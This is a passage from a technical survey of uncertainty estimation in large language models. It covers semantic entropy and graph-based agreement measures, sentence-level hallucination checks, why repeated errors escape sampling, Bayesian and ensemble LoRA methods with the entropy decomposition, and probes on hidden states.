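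Suppose a model answers the question about Australia's capital ten times. Six answers give Canberra, in three wordings used twice each. Three give Sydney, each in a different wording, and one gives Melbourne. If we count each distinct string separately, three strings have a share of 0.2 each and four have a share of 0.1 each, so the entropy is 1.89 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If we group the answers by meaning, the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.90. If all ten answers were different wordings of Canberra, the entropy over strings would be 2.30, the maximum for ten samples, and the entropy over meanings would be 0.

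Semantic entropy values from different papers may not be comparable. The 2023 paper estimated the entropy by averaging the negative logarithms of the group totals, weighting every group equally. For the three shares above, that gives 1.34 instead of 0.90.

Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on OPT models with up to 30 billion parameters. The largest model's ten sampled answers to a trivia question had 1.9 distinct meanings on average when the model was right and 3.9 when it was wrong. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on these questions, compared with 0.79 for counting the distinct meanings. On questions about a supplied paragraph, the figures were 0.77 and 0.66.

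The 2024 paper tested six chat models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on five question sets that ranged from trivia to biology and school mathematics. The models had to answer in full sentences. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 over the 30 combinations of model and question set, compared with 0.691 for entropy over strings. Aichberger and colleagues' results for a single greedy answer do not favour sampling as clearly.

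Semantic entropy also depends on how finely the entailment test separates meanings. One model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The test put these in different groups, so a correct answer looked like a confabulation. Questions with several valid answers raise the entropy in a similar way.

Related measures have done better still on newer models. Ou and colleagues compared 21 methods on models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3 families, using trivia, mathematics and programming tasks. Two measures by Lin and colleagues, which also compare sampled answers but allow for degrees of similarity, performed best overall. Each method's performance depended on the task and on whether the model reasoned before answering.

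### Partial agreement

Semantic entropy treats two answers as either the same or different. Lin and colleagues give the example of the question "What city was Zeus the patron god of?", to which a model might reply "Olympia" or "Greece". These answers differ in meaning but don't conflict. They therefore give each pair of answers a similarity between 0 and 1, such as the probability that one entails the other, averaged over both directions. The answers then form a network, or graph, in which similar answers have strong links.

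An answer's degree is the sum of its similarities to all *m* answers, including itself. Dividing the degree by *m* gives a confidence score for that answer. The uncertainty about the question is one minus the average similarity *w* over all pairs:

$$U_{\text{Deg}} = 1 - \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}$$

In the Australian example, if the similarity is 1 within a group and 0 between groups, each Canberra answer has a confidence score of 0.6, each Sydney answer 0.3, and the Melbourne answer 0.1. The uncertainty is 0.54. Semantic entropy would give all ten answers the same value because it scores the question as a whole, whereas the degree also shows which answer to prefer.

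The second measure estimates the number of distinct meanings. It arranges the similarities in a matrix *W* and the degrees along the diagonal of a matrix *D*, and computes the eigenvalues λ of the graph's Laplacian:

$$L = I - D^{-1/2} W D^{-1/2}, \qquad U_{\text{EigV}} = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \max(0,\, 1-\lambda_k)$$

If all similarities are 0 or 1, each separate group contributes one eigenvalue of 0 and the others equal 1, so the sum is the number of groups, here three. Intermediate similarities give fractions, so two answers with a similarity of 0.5 count as 1.33 meanings. If eight answers had been Canberra, one Sydney and one Melbourne, the eigenvalue measure would still be three, but the degree measure would fall from 0.54 to 0.34.

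In Lin and colleagues' tests, a 13-billion-parameter Llama model answered 62% of trivia questions correctly, and about 90% of the half that the degree measure rated most certain. They also compared the degree measure with semantic entropy by averaging accuracy on the remaining questions as the system declined more and more of them. The degree measure did better for the same Llama model (85.3% versus 79.2%) but slightly worse for Llama 2 (93.1% versus 94.0%).

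How similarity was measured mattered more than the choice between degrees and eigenvalues, and entailment worked better than the absence of contradiction. For example, when asked why the plague of Athens was so devastating, a model gave answers such as "There's no cure" and "a large flock of birds". These don't contradict each other, so a measure based on contradiction gave low uncertainty, even though most of the answers were useless.

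Some methods combine agreement with token probabilities. The software toolkit in *UQLM* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) includes two, semantic density and CoCoA. Semantic density scores a particular answer by how close the samples are to it in meaning, giving more weight to more probable samples. If every sample either matches the answer completely or not at all, the score is the matching samples' share of the total probability. CoCoA combines the model's confidence in the answer it wrote with that answer's agreement with the samples. In principle this can help when all the samples agree on every question, because agreement alone then can't rank the questions by uncertainty.

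### Long answers

Agreement is harder to measure for a text that makes many statements, since two biographies of the same person can agree on the birthplace and differ on the career. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) checks each sentence separately. It generates a main passage at a temperature of 0 and then 20 more passages at a temperature of 1. In the most accurate version, a language model judges whether each of the 20 other passages supports a given sentence of the main passage. The sentence's score is the share of passages that don't support it. Versions that need less computation use a small entailment model or look for words that rarely appear in the other passages.

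The researchers had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and had annotators check all 1,908 sentences. Because 73% contained errors, an error detector that gave every sentence the same score would have an area under the precision-recall curve of 73 out of 100. SelfCheckGPT reached 93.4 with the language model as judge and 92.5 with the entailment model. The best method based on GPT-3's own token probabilities reached 87.5.

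For whole passages, SelfCheckGPT's scores correlated at 0.78 with human ratings, compared with 0.58 for the best probability-based score. Replacing the 20 samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article raised the correlation to 0.86. Agreement is therefore most useful when there is no reliable text to check against.

SelfCheckGPT rates one passage against the others. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* describes LUQ, another method for long texts, which instead averages the entailment probabilities over pairs of samples to give one score for the whole set.

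A sentence can mix true and false statements, so Farquhar and colleagues split texts further, into single factual claims. They don't check a claim by regenerating its sentence, because the new version may cover different facts, such as the person's family instead of their profession. They have a language model write questions that each claim would answer. The original model then answers each question three times without being shown the biography's claim as the answer. The system computes the semantic entropy of these answers together with the original claim and averages it over the questions.

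One test of semantic entropy used 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people. Semantic entropy picked out false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. It also gave higher accuracy than a more elaborate version of that self-check until the system had rejected a fifth of the claims, after which the elaborate version was slightly ahead. With only 150 claims, small differences like this one don't mean much.

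### What sampling costs

Drawing ten samples means generating ten extra answers and then comparing them. The graph measures compare every pair in both directions, which takes 90 entailment calls for the 45 pairs among ten samples and 380 calls for 20 samples. Semantic entropy can use fewer calls because it compares each new answer with only one member of each group. If all ten answers agree, it compares only nine pairs.

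Kuhn and colleagues compared answers using an entailment model with 1.5 billion parameters, and each comparison took less time than generating a single token with the main model. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for most of their tests, so each comparison required a call to a large language model. SelfCheckGPT's most accurate version also takes a lot of computation, since checking a passage of eight sentences requires 20 extra passages and 160 judgments. With two questions per claim, checking a biography of seven claims requires 42 new answers, as well as calls to extract the claims, write the questions and compare the answers.

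A few samples are often enough. Lin and colleagues found that three made a large difference, and SelfCheckGPT's correlation with human ratings fell only from 0.78 to 0.76 when it used four samples instead of 20. The compute needed for sampling is more of a problem for models that reason at length, since each sample may run to thousands of tokens. Probes that predict semantic entropy from a model's internal activations can make sampling unnecessary.

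### When the model repeats its mistake

Comparing sampled answers can't expose an error that the model makes every time. *SAC3* (2023) describes how ChatGPT consistently gave the wrong answer to the question "Is pi smaller than 3.2?" *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that when Llama 3 8B answered general-knowledge questions incorrectly, all ten samples were identical about 12% of the time. Farquhar and colleagues designed their method to detect arbitrary errors, and they don't expect it to catch misconceptions learned from training data.

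Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much this matters. They generated a greedy answer and 15 samples for each question, and called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers had the same meaning. They then tested how well several methods could distinguish correct answers from self-consistent errors and, separately, from other errors. They used four models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families and two question sets. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the eight combinations of model and question set.

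| Method | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

Semantic entropy failed largely because of how the researchers selected the errors. If all the samples give the same wrong answer, their discrete semantic entropy is zero, the lowest possible value, so a correct answer can at best tie with it. The selection didn't force the other methods to fail, but they all did worse on repeated errors. The low figures for token probabilities also suggest that hybrids such as CoCoA will gain little on wrong answers that every sample shares, where they would be most useful.

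Larger models may not solve the problem. Tan and colleagues counted both kinds of error in Qwen2.5 and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. As the models grew, errors that varied between answers became much rarer, but repeated errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common, so they made up a growing share of the mistakes.

Reasoning has a similar effect. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, so the weights stayed the same. Each model answered every question eight times. The study measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same question, drawn at random, would match. If *n* is the number of wrong answers and *n*ₐ is how many of them give answer *a*, this chance is

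$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

In the Australian example, the wrong answers are three Sydneys and one Melbourne, so *C* is 0.5.

The chance was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons, which covered both models and five question sets. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model and from 0.30 to 0.49 for the larger one. The increase also appeared in all nine comparisons limited to problems on which the model made at least two errors both with and without reasoning. This suggests that it did not arise simply because the errors left after reasoning came from harder problems. Reasoning therefore reduces the number of mistakes but makes the remaining ones harder to detect by sampling. It also makes voting, where a system returns the most common answer, less effective on problems the model usually gets wrong.

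Althoubi also cites measurements by Ding (2026) on difficult multiple-choice science questions. When more than 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed on an answer, that answer was wrong 48% of the time. Students on a graduate course did the runs and didn't record the exact model version, so the figure is only a rough guide.

One possible fix is to rephrase the question and see whether the answer changes. A model that wrongly denies that pi is smaller than 3.2 might correctly agree that 3.2 is larger than pi, and the conflict would reveal the error. Reordering the options of a multiple-choice question works similarly. In Ding's data, reordering lowered the accuracy of the majority answer from 50% to 29%, which suggests that some of the agreement came from an option's position rather than its content. Rephrasing is unlikely to help with a misconception that the model has learned in many wordings.

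*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* proposes training models to give more varied answers when they are uncertain. One version trains on several wordings of each answer, and another rewards varied sets of answers. But the answers have to differ in meaning, because rewording the same wrong answer would leave semantic entropy at zero.

Another fix is to use a second model, because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error. Tan and colleagues therefore feed the first model's answer to a second model, train a probe on the second model's internal activations, and combine its score with the score from a probe on the first model. For repeated errors, this raised the AUROC of probes trained on the other question set from 0.69–0.79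 to 0.79–0.88.

Much of the gain can come from using a stronger checker. In one test, a probe on Qwen2.5-7B detected that model's repeated errors with an AUROC of 0.825. A probe on Llama 3.1 70B reached 0.874 alone, and combining the two added only 0.005. Combining the Qwen probe with one on a 3-billion-parameter model raised the score to 0.845, although the smaller model's probe alone did slightly worse than Qwen's.

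## Disagreement between models: ensembles and Bayesian methods

A second model can expose the first one's errors because it has different weights, the numbers that a network learns in training. Most methods that use disagreement between models make several versions of one model rather than using another company's. They run every version on the same input and treat disagreement as a sign that the training data didn't determine the answer.

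### A distribution over weights

Training normally ends with one set of weights, although many other sets would fit the training data about as well. These sets give similar predictions for familiar inputs but can differ on unfamiliar ones. Bayesian methods therefore work with a probability distribution over weights. They start with a prior *p(θ)*, which describes how plausible each set of weights *θ* is before training, and update it with the training data *D* using Bayes' rule:

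$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)}{\int p(D \mid \theta')\,p(\theta')\,d\theta'}$$

The result is the posterior. To predict an output, one averages the predictions of all possible weights, each in proportion to its posterior probability. In practice, *M* samples stand in for all of them:

$$p(y \mid x) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\,p(\theta \mid D)\,d\theta \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y \mid x, \theta_m)$$

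If three versions of a sentiment classifier give "positive" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the averaged prediction is 0.7.

The posterior can't be computed exactly because the integral in Bayes' rule covers every possible set of weights. Even if each weight could take only two values, a model with 7 billion weights would have 2 to the power of 7 billion possible sets, and scoring each one would mean running the model on all the training data. Practical methods therefore use a few versions of the model, often three to ten, and differ mainly in how they obtain them.

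### Ways to get several versions

Monte Carlo dropout, which Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed in 2016, needs only one trained network. Dropout switches off random units at each training step so that the network doesn't depend too much on any of them. Developers usually turn dropout off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, runs each input through the network several times with different units switched off, and averages the predictions.

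A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained separately from different random starting points. In Bayesian terms, the ensemble approximates the posterior by a set of narrow peaks, one at each member's weights (*Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles*, 2024). The storage it needs, and the compute for training and prediction, grow with the number of members, which is a serious problem for large language models. One copy of LLaMA-13b, which has 13 billion parameters, takes up 25 gigabytes (Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph, *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning*, 2023).

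Their solution is to share one large model and vary only a small addition to it. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a common way to fine-tune a model, which means training it further for a particular task. It freezes each original weight matrix *W*₀ that it adapts and learns a correction, the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If *W*₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, *B* might have only 8 columns and *A* 8 rows. Training then adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The number 8 is called the rank, and the pair of matrices is called an adapter. For LLaMA-13b, a complete set of adapters takes 30 megabytes and loads in 0.1 seconds, so a computer can load the large model once and swap the adapters. Each ensemble member still needs its own training run and pass through the whole model.

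The Laplace approximation needs only one trained adapter. It measures how sharply the training loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values, and fits a normal distribution over the weights that is narrow in steep directions and wide in flat ones. To make a prediction, it treats the network as linear near the trained weights, which turns the spread of the weights into a spread of the raw scores. Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) found in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* that this avoids repeated passes through the network but takes far more memory than the other methods, especially with larger models.

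BLoB learns the spread during fine-tuning instead. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *BLoB*, give each entry of *A* a mean and a standard deviation, while the entries of *B* remain ordinary numbers. At each training step, the method draws random values for *A* and adjusts the means, the standard deviations and *B* to reduce

$$-\mathbb{E}_{q(A)}\left[\ln p(D \mid A, B)\right] + \text{KL}\left[q(A)\,\|\,p(A)\right]$$

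The first term is the loss on the training data, averaged over the learned distribution *q(A)*. The second measures how far *q(A)* is from the prior *p(A)*. This second term grows without limit as a standard deviation approaches zero, so training can't remove the randomness. To make a prediction, the method typically draws ten versions of *A* and averages their outputs.

*Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents TFB, a method that skips this training and adds random noise to a finished adapter. One number controls the amount of noise in all layers, and a search finds the largest amount that changes the average loss on 500 training examples by no more than 0.3%.

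| Method | What is trained | What runs at test time | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | One network or adapter | About ten passes with dropout on | Slower predictions |
| Deep ensemble | Several whole networks | One pass through each | Training and storage |
| Adapter ensemble | Several adapters for one frozen model | One pass with each | Repeated fine-tuning, slower predictions |
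| Laplace approximation | One adapter, then an estimate of curvature | One pass plus gradients | Memory |
| BLoB | One adapter with means and standard deviations | About ten passes with random draws | Slower predictions |
| TFB | Nothing new, given a finished adapter | About ten passes with random noise | Slower predictions |

In Shi and colleagues' tests, training with BLoB took 8% to 21% longer than training with ordinary LoRA. On the largest training set, BLoB took 7,251 seconds, while TFB's search took only 1,452. But TFB starts from a trained adapter, and training that adapter took 6,489 seconds, for a total of 7,941. TFB therefore saves time only for someone who already has an adapter.

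### Splitting the total uncertainty

Averaging the versions' predictions gives one prediction but doesn't show whether the versions disagreed. If two versions of a yes-or-no classifier give "yes" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their average is 0.5, the same as if both had given 0.5. The entropy decomposition distinguishes these cases.

It starts from the mutual information between the output and the weights, which measures how far each version's prediction is from the average prediction:

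$$I[y;\theta \mid x] = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left[\sum_y p(y \mid x,\theta)\,\ln\frac{p(y \mid x,\theta)}{p(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The logarithm of the fraction is a difference of two logarithms, so the expression splits into two parts. The part with ln *p(y | x, θ)* is minus the average entropy of the individual versions. In the other part, ln *p(y | x)* is the same for every version, so averaging over the versions turns *p(y | x, θ)* into *p(y | x)* and leaves the entropy of the average prediction. Rearranging gives

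$$H[y \mid x] = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left[H[y \mid x,\theta]\right] + I[y;\theta \mid x]$$

The total uncertainty is therefore the versions' average uncertainty plus their disagreement. Researchers usually interpret the first term as aleatoric uncertainty and the second as epistemic.

In both examples the average prediction is 0.5, so the total entropy is 0.693 nats. When one version gives 0.9 and the other 0.1, each has an entropy of 0.325, which leaves 0.368 for disagreement. When both give 0.5, each has an entropy of 0.693 and the disagreement is zero. The disagreement is also zero when both give 0.9 to a wrong answer, and the total entropy is then only 0.325, so an ensemble can't reveal a mistake that all its members make with confidence.

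### From labels to sentences

Malinin and Gales extended the decomposition to translation and speech recognition. The equation also holds when *y* is a whole sentence, but there are too many possible sentences to sum over. The researchers therefore used beam search, which keeps several promising partial outputs at each decoding step. They computed their estimates from the outputs it found, up to five for a translation and 20 for a speech transcript, and gave more weight to the more probable ones.

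At each position in an output, the method computes the entropy of the ensemble's averaged next-token distribution and subtracts the average entropy of the members' distributions. It then averages these differences over positions and outputs. This requires no extra decoding.

The estimate loses some information. It ignores outputs that beam search didn't find. It also wouldn't reach the true mutual information even with unlimited samples, because that requires outputs drawn from each member separately, and these come from the ensemble as a whole. Malinin and Gales therefore proposed reverse mutual information, which swaps the two distributions:

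$$M[y,\theta \mid x] = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left[\sum_y p(y \mid x)\,\ln\frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x,\theta)}\right]$$

Samples from the whole ensemble do converge to this quantity. For the versions that give 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.51 instead of 0.37. However, it doesn't divide total uncertainty cleanly into two kinds.

In one experiment, ten English-to-German translation models received inputs unlike the news text in the ordinary test set. The AUROC in this experiment is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen ordinary one.

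| Unfamiliar input | Total uncertainty | Reverse mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts of books read aloud | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| English with its words in random order | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| French | 0.22 | 0.80 |
| German | 0.35 | 0.89 |

The ensemble often copied French or German input into its output with high confidence. Its total uncertainty was therefore lower on these inputs than on normal English sentences, which explains the AUROCs below 0.5. Disagreement between the models still detected most of these inputs.

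Total uncertainty was better than reverse mutual information at finding poor translations of ordinary news text, with a prediction rejection ratio of 0.46 compared with 0.29. This makes sense because a sentence can be hard to translate even when all the models are equally unsure about it. In speech recognition, the two kinds of measure detected unfamiliar inputs about equally well.

### Gains on large language models

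Most tests on large models use multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single token, so the original decomposition applies directly. Wang, Shi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on six sets of common-sense questions. The table gives the ECE averaged over the six sets.

| Method | Average ECE |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 0.18 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.17 |
| Ensemble of three adapters | 0.19 |
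| Laplace approximation | 0.12 |
| BLoB, using only the means | 0.12 |
| BLoB, averaging ten draws | 0.05 |

BLoB and the ordinary adapter both answered about 78% of the questions correctly, but BLoB was better calibrated. Part of this improvement came from training with random weights, since BLoB was better calibrated than the ordinary adapter even when it used only the mean weights. The rest came from averaging predictions over random draws of the weights. The Laplace approximation was unreliable, with an expected calibration error of 0.04 on one question set and 0.33 on another.

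In Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph's experiments on LLaMA-13b, an ensemble of five adapters improved accuracy and calibration much more than five passes with dropout. But the ensemble could still be badly overconfident when it had little training data. After fine-tuning on 411 science and mathematics questions, it answered 41% of the test questions correctly and had an ECE of 0.40. Averaging can't remove overconfidence that all members share. Penalising large entries in *B* much more heavily than usual prevented the most extreme overconfidence.

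These comparisons leave out temperature scaling, a much simpler method. Samplawski and colleagues tested it on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. On a standard set of elementary science questions, an ordinary adapter with temperature scaling was about as well calibrated as BLoB or TFB at every model size. One reason is that newer models already answer most of the test questions correctly. On one test set, fine-tuning raised accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.8%, so the tests mostly measure how well a method corrects the model's existing probabilities.

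The same study found clearer benefits when training data were scarce. On two-option common-sense questions, the Bayesian methods were better calibrated than ordinary fine-tuning when the training set was small, but the difference disappeared as the set grew. Most of these methods also helped when the model's uncertainty determined which examples to label next. Samplawski and colleagues conclude that someone who mainly wants a well-calibrated classifier should collect a validation set and use temperature scaling.

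Newer methods try to reduce the computing resources that the Bayesian approach needs. *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports reductions in ECE of up to 84% on models with 7 to 30 billion parameters, using about 1.2 times the training resources of LoRA. An adapter of rank 8 is a sum of eight simple components, and *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that switches these components off at random, so it needs a distribution over only a few numbers per layer. Given how well temperature scaling does, a large reduction in ECE compared with plain LoRA is only weak evidence that such a method is worth using.

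The evidence on unfamiliar inputs is mixed. Wang, Shi and colleagues gave college physics questions to models fine-tuned on elementary science. Every method answered only about 30% of them correctly, and the ECE was 0.30 for the ordinary adapter, 0.18 for BLoB and 0.14 for the Laplace approximation. TFB, applied to an ordinary adapter for Llama 3.1 8B, lowered the ECE on college chemistry from 0.32 to 0.15. When Samplawski and colleagues added heavy noise to medical images, the Bayesian methods gave higher uncertainty on misclassified images than ordinary fine-tuning did, but temperature scaling was again competitive.

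A system with usefully lower confidence on hard questions may still fail to detect unfamiliar inputs. Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph tested this by using the ensemble's highest answer probability to separate familiar from unfamiliar subjects. In some tests the AUROC was around 0.5 or lower. They suspect that a model can't flag questions from a new subject if it has learned to answer them. Methods that measure an input's distance from the training data address the problem more directly.

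### How independent the members are

An ensemble works best when its members make different mistakes. Suppose the error in each member's probability has variance σ², and the errors of any two members have correlation ρ. The error of the average of *M* members then has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M}\right)$$

If the members' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten members reduces the variance to 55% of a single member's, and averaging a thousand reduces it only to 50%. The members' disagreement also reflects only the part of the error they don't share, so it makes the ensemble look more reliable than it is.

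Models that use different adapters on the same original model are similar, since they share nearly all their weights. In Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph's tests, each further adapter helped less than the one before. They also found that varying only the random starting values or only the order of the training data was enough to make the adapters differ, but the order of the data contributed more. Rules that keep the adapters close to the original model can remove most of the benefit of an ensemble.

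Large networks may also disagree less simply because they are large, possibly because a wide network already behaves like an average of many smaller ones. In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024), doubling the width of small image classifiers lowered their average disagreement from 0.040 to 0.031 on handwritten digits, but only from 0.228 to 0.225 on pictures of clothing. The size of the effect in language models is uncertain because these classifiers are tiny by comparison.

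A prompt ensemble varies the instructions instead of the weights. It gives one model several wordings of the same task and averages the answer probabilities. If three wordings give the correct answer probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3, the average is 0.6. Ou and colleagues list one such method, BayesPE, as needing little computation and no further training. Language models can be sensitive to small changes in wording, and averaging reduces this effect. But, like rephrasing a question, it is unlikely to correct a misconception the model has learned.

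Using different language models adds more variety. Their vocabularies usually differ, so researchers can't average their next-token probabilities directly, but they can compare the models' complete answers or their probabilities for fixed options. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, a second model seldom shared the first one's repeated errors, but when it did, comparing their answers would not reveal the error.

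When different models agree on a wrong answer, shared training data is a likely cause. Developers use much of the same public text, so a misconception that is common there can enter models from different companies. Adding more models trained on that text wouldn't remove the error. Checking the answer against a reliable document is more useful.

### The dispute over the two kinds of uncertainty

The entropy decomposition is a mathematical identity, but researchers dispute whether its terms represent aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Besides the conflicts of definition described earlier, Kirchhof and colleagues point to a third view, in which epistemic uncertainty depends on how far an input is from the training data. If the members of an ensemble agree on a very unusual input, epistemic uncertainty is low by the disagreement definition but high by this one.

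The decomposition also doesn't account for a chatbot's ability to ask for clarification. If every member of an ensemble divides its probability equally between two readings of an ambiguous question, the disagreement is zero and all the uncertainty counts as aleatoric, or irreducible. Kirchhof and colleagues cite Armen Der Kiureghian and Ove Ditlevsen, who argued in 2009, writing about engineering models, that uncertainty counts as reducible until someone decides to stop gathering information. By this argument, a chatbot's uncertainty becomes irreducible when it stops asking questions and reducible again if it resumes. On this view, the labels describe what a developer plans to reduce rather than a property of the uncertainty itself.

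The two estimates can also be hard to separate in practice. In experiments by Mucsányi and others that the paper cites, aleatoric estimates detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as epistemic estimates did, although the epistemic ones are meant to do this. Some mixing is expected in theory, because a model with little information about an input also can't reliably estimate how much randomness to expect there.

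One reply is that the results depend on the task. The near-perfect correlation that Kirchhof and colleagues reproduce comes from image classifiers. In Malinin and Gales's translation tests, total uncertainty was lower for French inputs than for English ones, while disagreement was higher, so the two measures carried different information. Hu and colleagues accept that the boundary is unclear but see a use for the split in translation, where it can help tell ambiguous reference translations from unfamiliar inputs.

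Kirchhof and colleagues still keep the two terms for choosing training data, and they concede that a single number is more practical than an explanation when another program has to decide whether to accept an answer. Their objection is strongest for conversations with people, where a system can report which answers are possible and what information is needed to choose between them.

Ou and colleagues also find the two categories too crude, but they replace them with a finer division based on whether uncertainty comes from the input, the weights, the token probabilities or the decoding procedure. This makes it easier to choose a method, since rephrasing a prompt tests for uncertainty from the input and an adapter ensemble tests for uncertainty from the weights. But it doesn't settle which uncertainty can be reduced, because an ambiguous question counts as input uncertainty whether or not the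 user is there to clarify it.

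## Signals inside the network

Some methods estimate uncertainty from the intermediate values a network computes before its token probabilities. They therefore need only one version of the model, and usually only one run, unlike an ensemble, which needs several versions.

### Hidden states and attention weights

A transformer, the kind of network behind most large language models, first turns each token into a list of numbers, then passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which changes it. The list after a given layer is the token's hidden state at that layer. OPT-6.7b and Llama 2 7B, two open models with about 7 billion parameters each, have 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers.

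Each layer contains several attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. Every component adds its own update to the hidden state, as Liang and colleagues write in this form:

$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell-1)} + \sum_{\text{heads } c} \Delta h_c^{(\ell)} + \Delta h_{\text{FFN}}^{(\ell)}$$

After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by a matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

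An attention head gives the current token and each earlier one a weight, and the weights add up to 1. After "The capital of Australia is", for example, a head might put most of its weight on "Australia". The model computes hidden states and attention weights anyway, so reading them takes little extra computation, but it requires full access to the model.

### Training a probe

Building a correctness probe takes five steps:

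1. Collect questions with known answers and let the model answer them.
2. Mark each answer right or wrong.
3. Save the hidden state at a chosen layer and token, often the last token of the answer.
4. Train a small classifier to predict the mark from the saved numbers, leaving the language model unchanged.
5. Test the classifier on new questions, preferably about topics absent from its training data.

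The simplest classifier is logistic regression, which learns one weight for each number in the hidden state, plus a constant *b*:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

If a hidden state had only two numbers, 2 and −1, with weights of 0.8 and 0.5 and a constant of −0.3, the sum would be 0.8 and the probability 0.69.

Early layers mostly represent the wording, and the last layer mostly predicts the next token, so researchers usually probe the layers in between. *PARALLAX* (2026) uses four layers between 60% and 85% of the way through the network. Using all four gave an AUROC 0.017 higher than any one of them alone.

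Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, used ready-made statements instead of the model's answers. They collected 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, such as cities and chemical elements. They made most of the false ones by replacing a fact with one from another row of a table, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They trained their probe, a small neural network, on five topics and tested it on the sixth. At the best of five layers, its accuracy averaged 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama 2 7B, compared with 50% for guessing. For Llama 2, accuracy ranged from 69% on chemical elements to 92% on cities.

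The probe did worse on 245 sentences generated by OPT. Its AUROC was at most 0.76, and its accuracy was at most 64% because it labeled too many sentences as true. Azaria and Mitchell then used 30% of the sentences to choose a stricter threshold, about 0.88 instead of 0.5, and accuracy on the rest rose to 71%. A probe can therefore need a new threshold even when its ranking is still useful.

### Predicting success before the answer

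Azaria and Mitchell's probe judges a finished statement. A score for the question alone would let a system decline before it has written anything.

Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained a model with 52 billion parameters to predict P(IK), short for "I know", the probability that it would answer a question correctly. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, the training data included the question 20 times with the label "knows" and 10 times with the label "doesn't know", so the best prediction was two thirds. An extra output at the last token of the question produced the prediction. Training changed the whole model as well as this output, so the results don't show how much information the original hidden states contained.

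The table gives the AUROC after training on trivia alone and after training on the first four tasks.

| Test task | Trained on trivia | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| School mathematics | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Calibration transferred less well than ranking. On the task of guessing a passage's last word, the model trained on trivia gave low probabilities throughout, and its Brier score was 0.43, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always predicting 0.5. A high P(IK) also needn't reflect knowledge, since a model that picks whole numbers from 1 to 100 at random will correctly "name a composite number" 74% of the time.

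These methods all need answers marked right or wrong. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) avoid this in *Semantic Entropy Probes* by training a probe to predict semantic entropy, which measures how spread out sampled answers are over different meanings. For each training question, they save a hidden state from a greedy answer, sample ten more answers, and label the semantic entropy high or low. They then train a logistic regression to predict the label from the saved state. Once trained, the probe needs only one answer, or none if it reads the hidden state at the last token of the question.

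The probes distinguished high from low semantic entropy with AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95. In one experiment, Llama 2 7B received a passage containing the answer to each trivia question. Its accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions also fell, although the probe had been trained without such passages.

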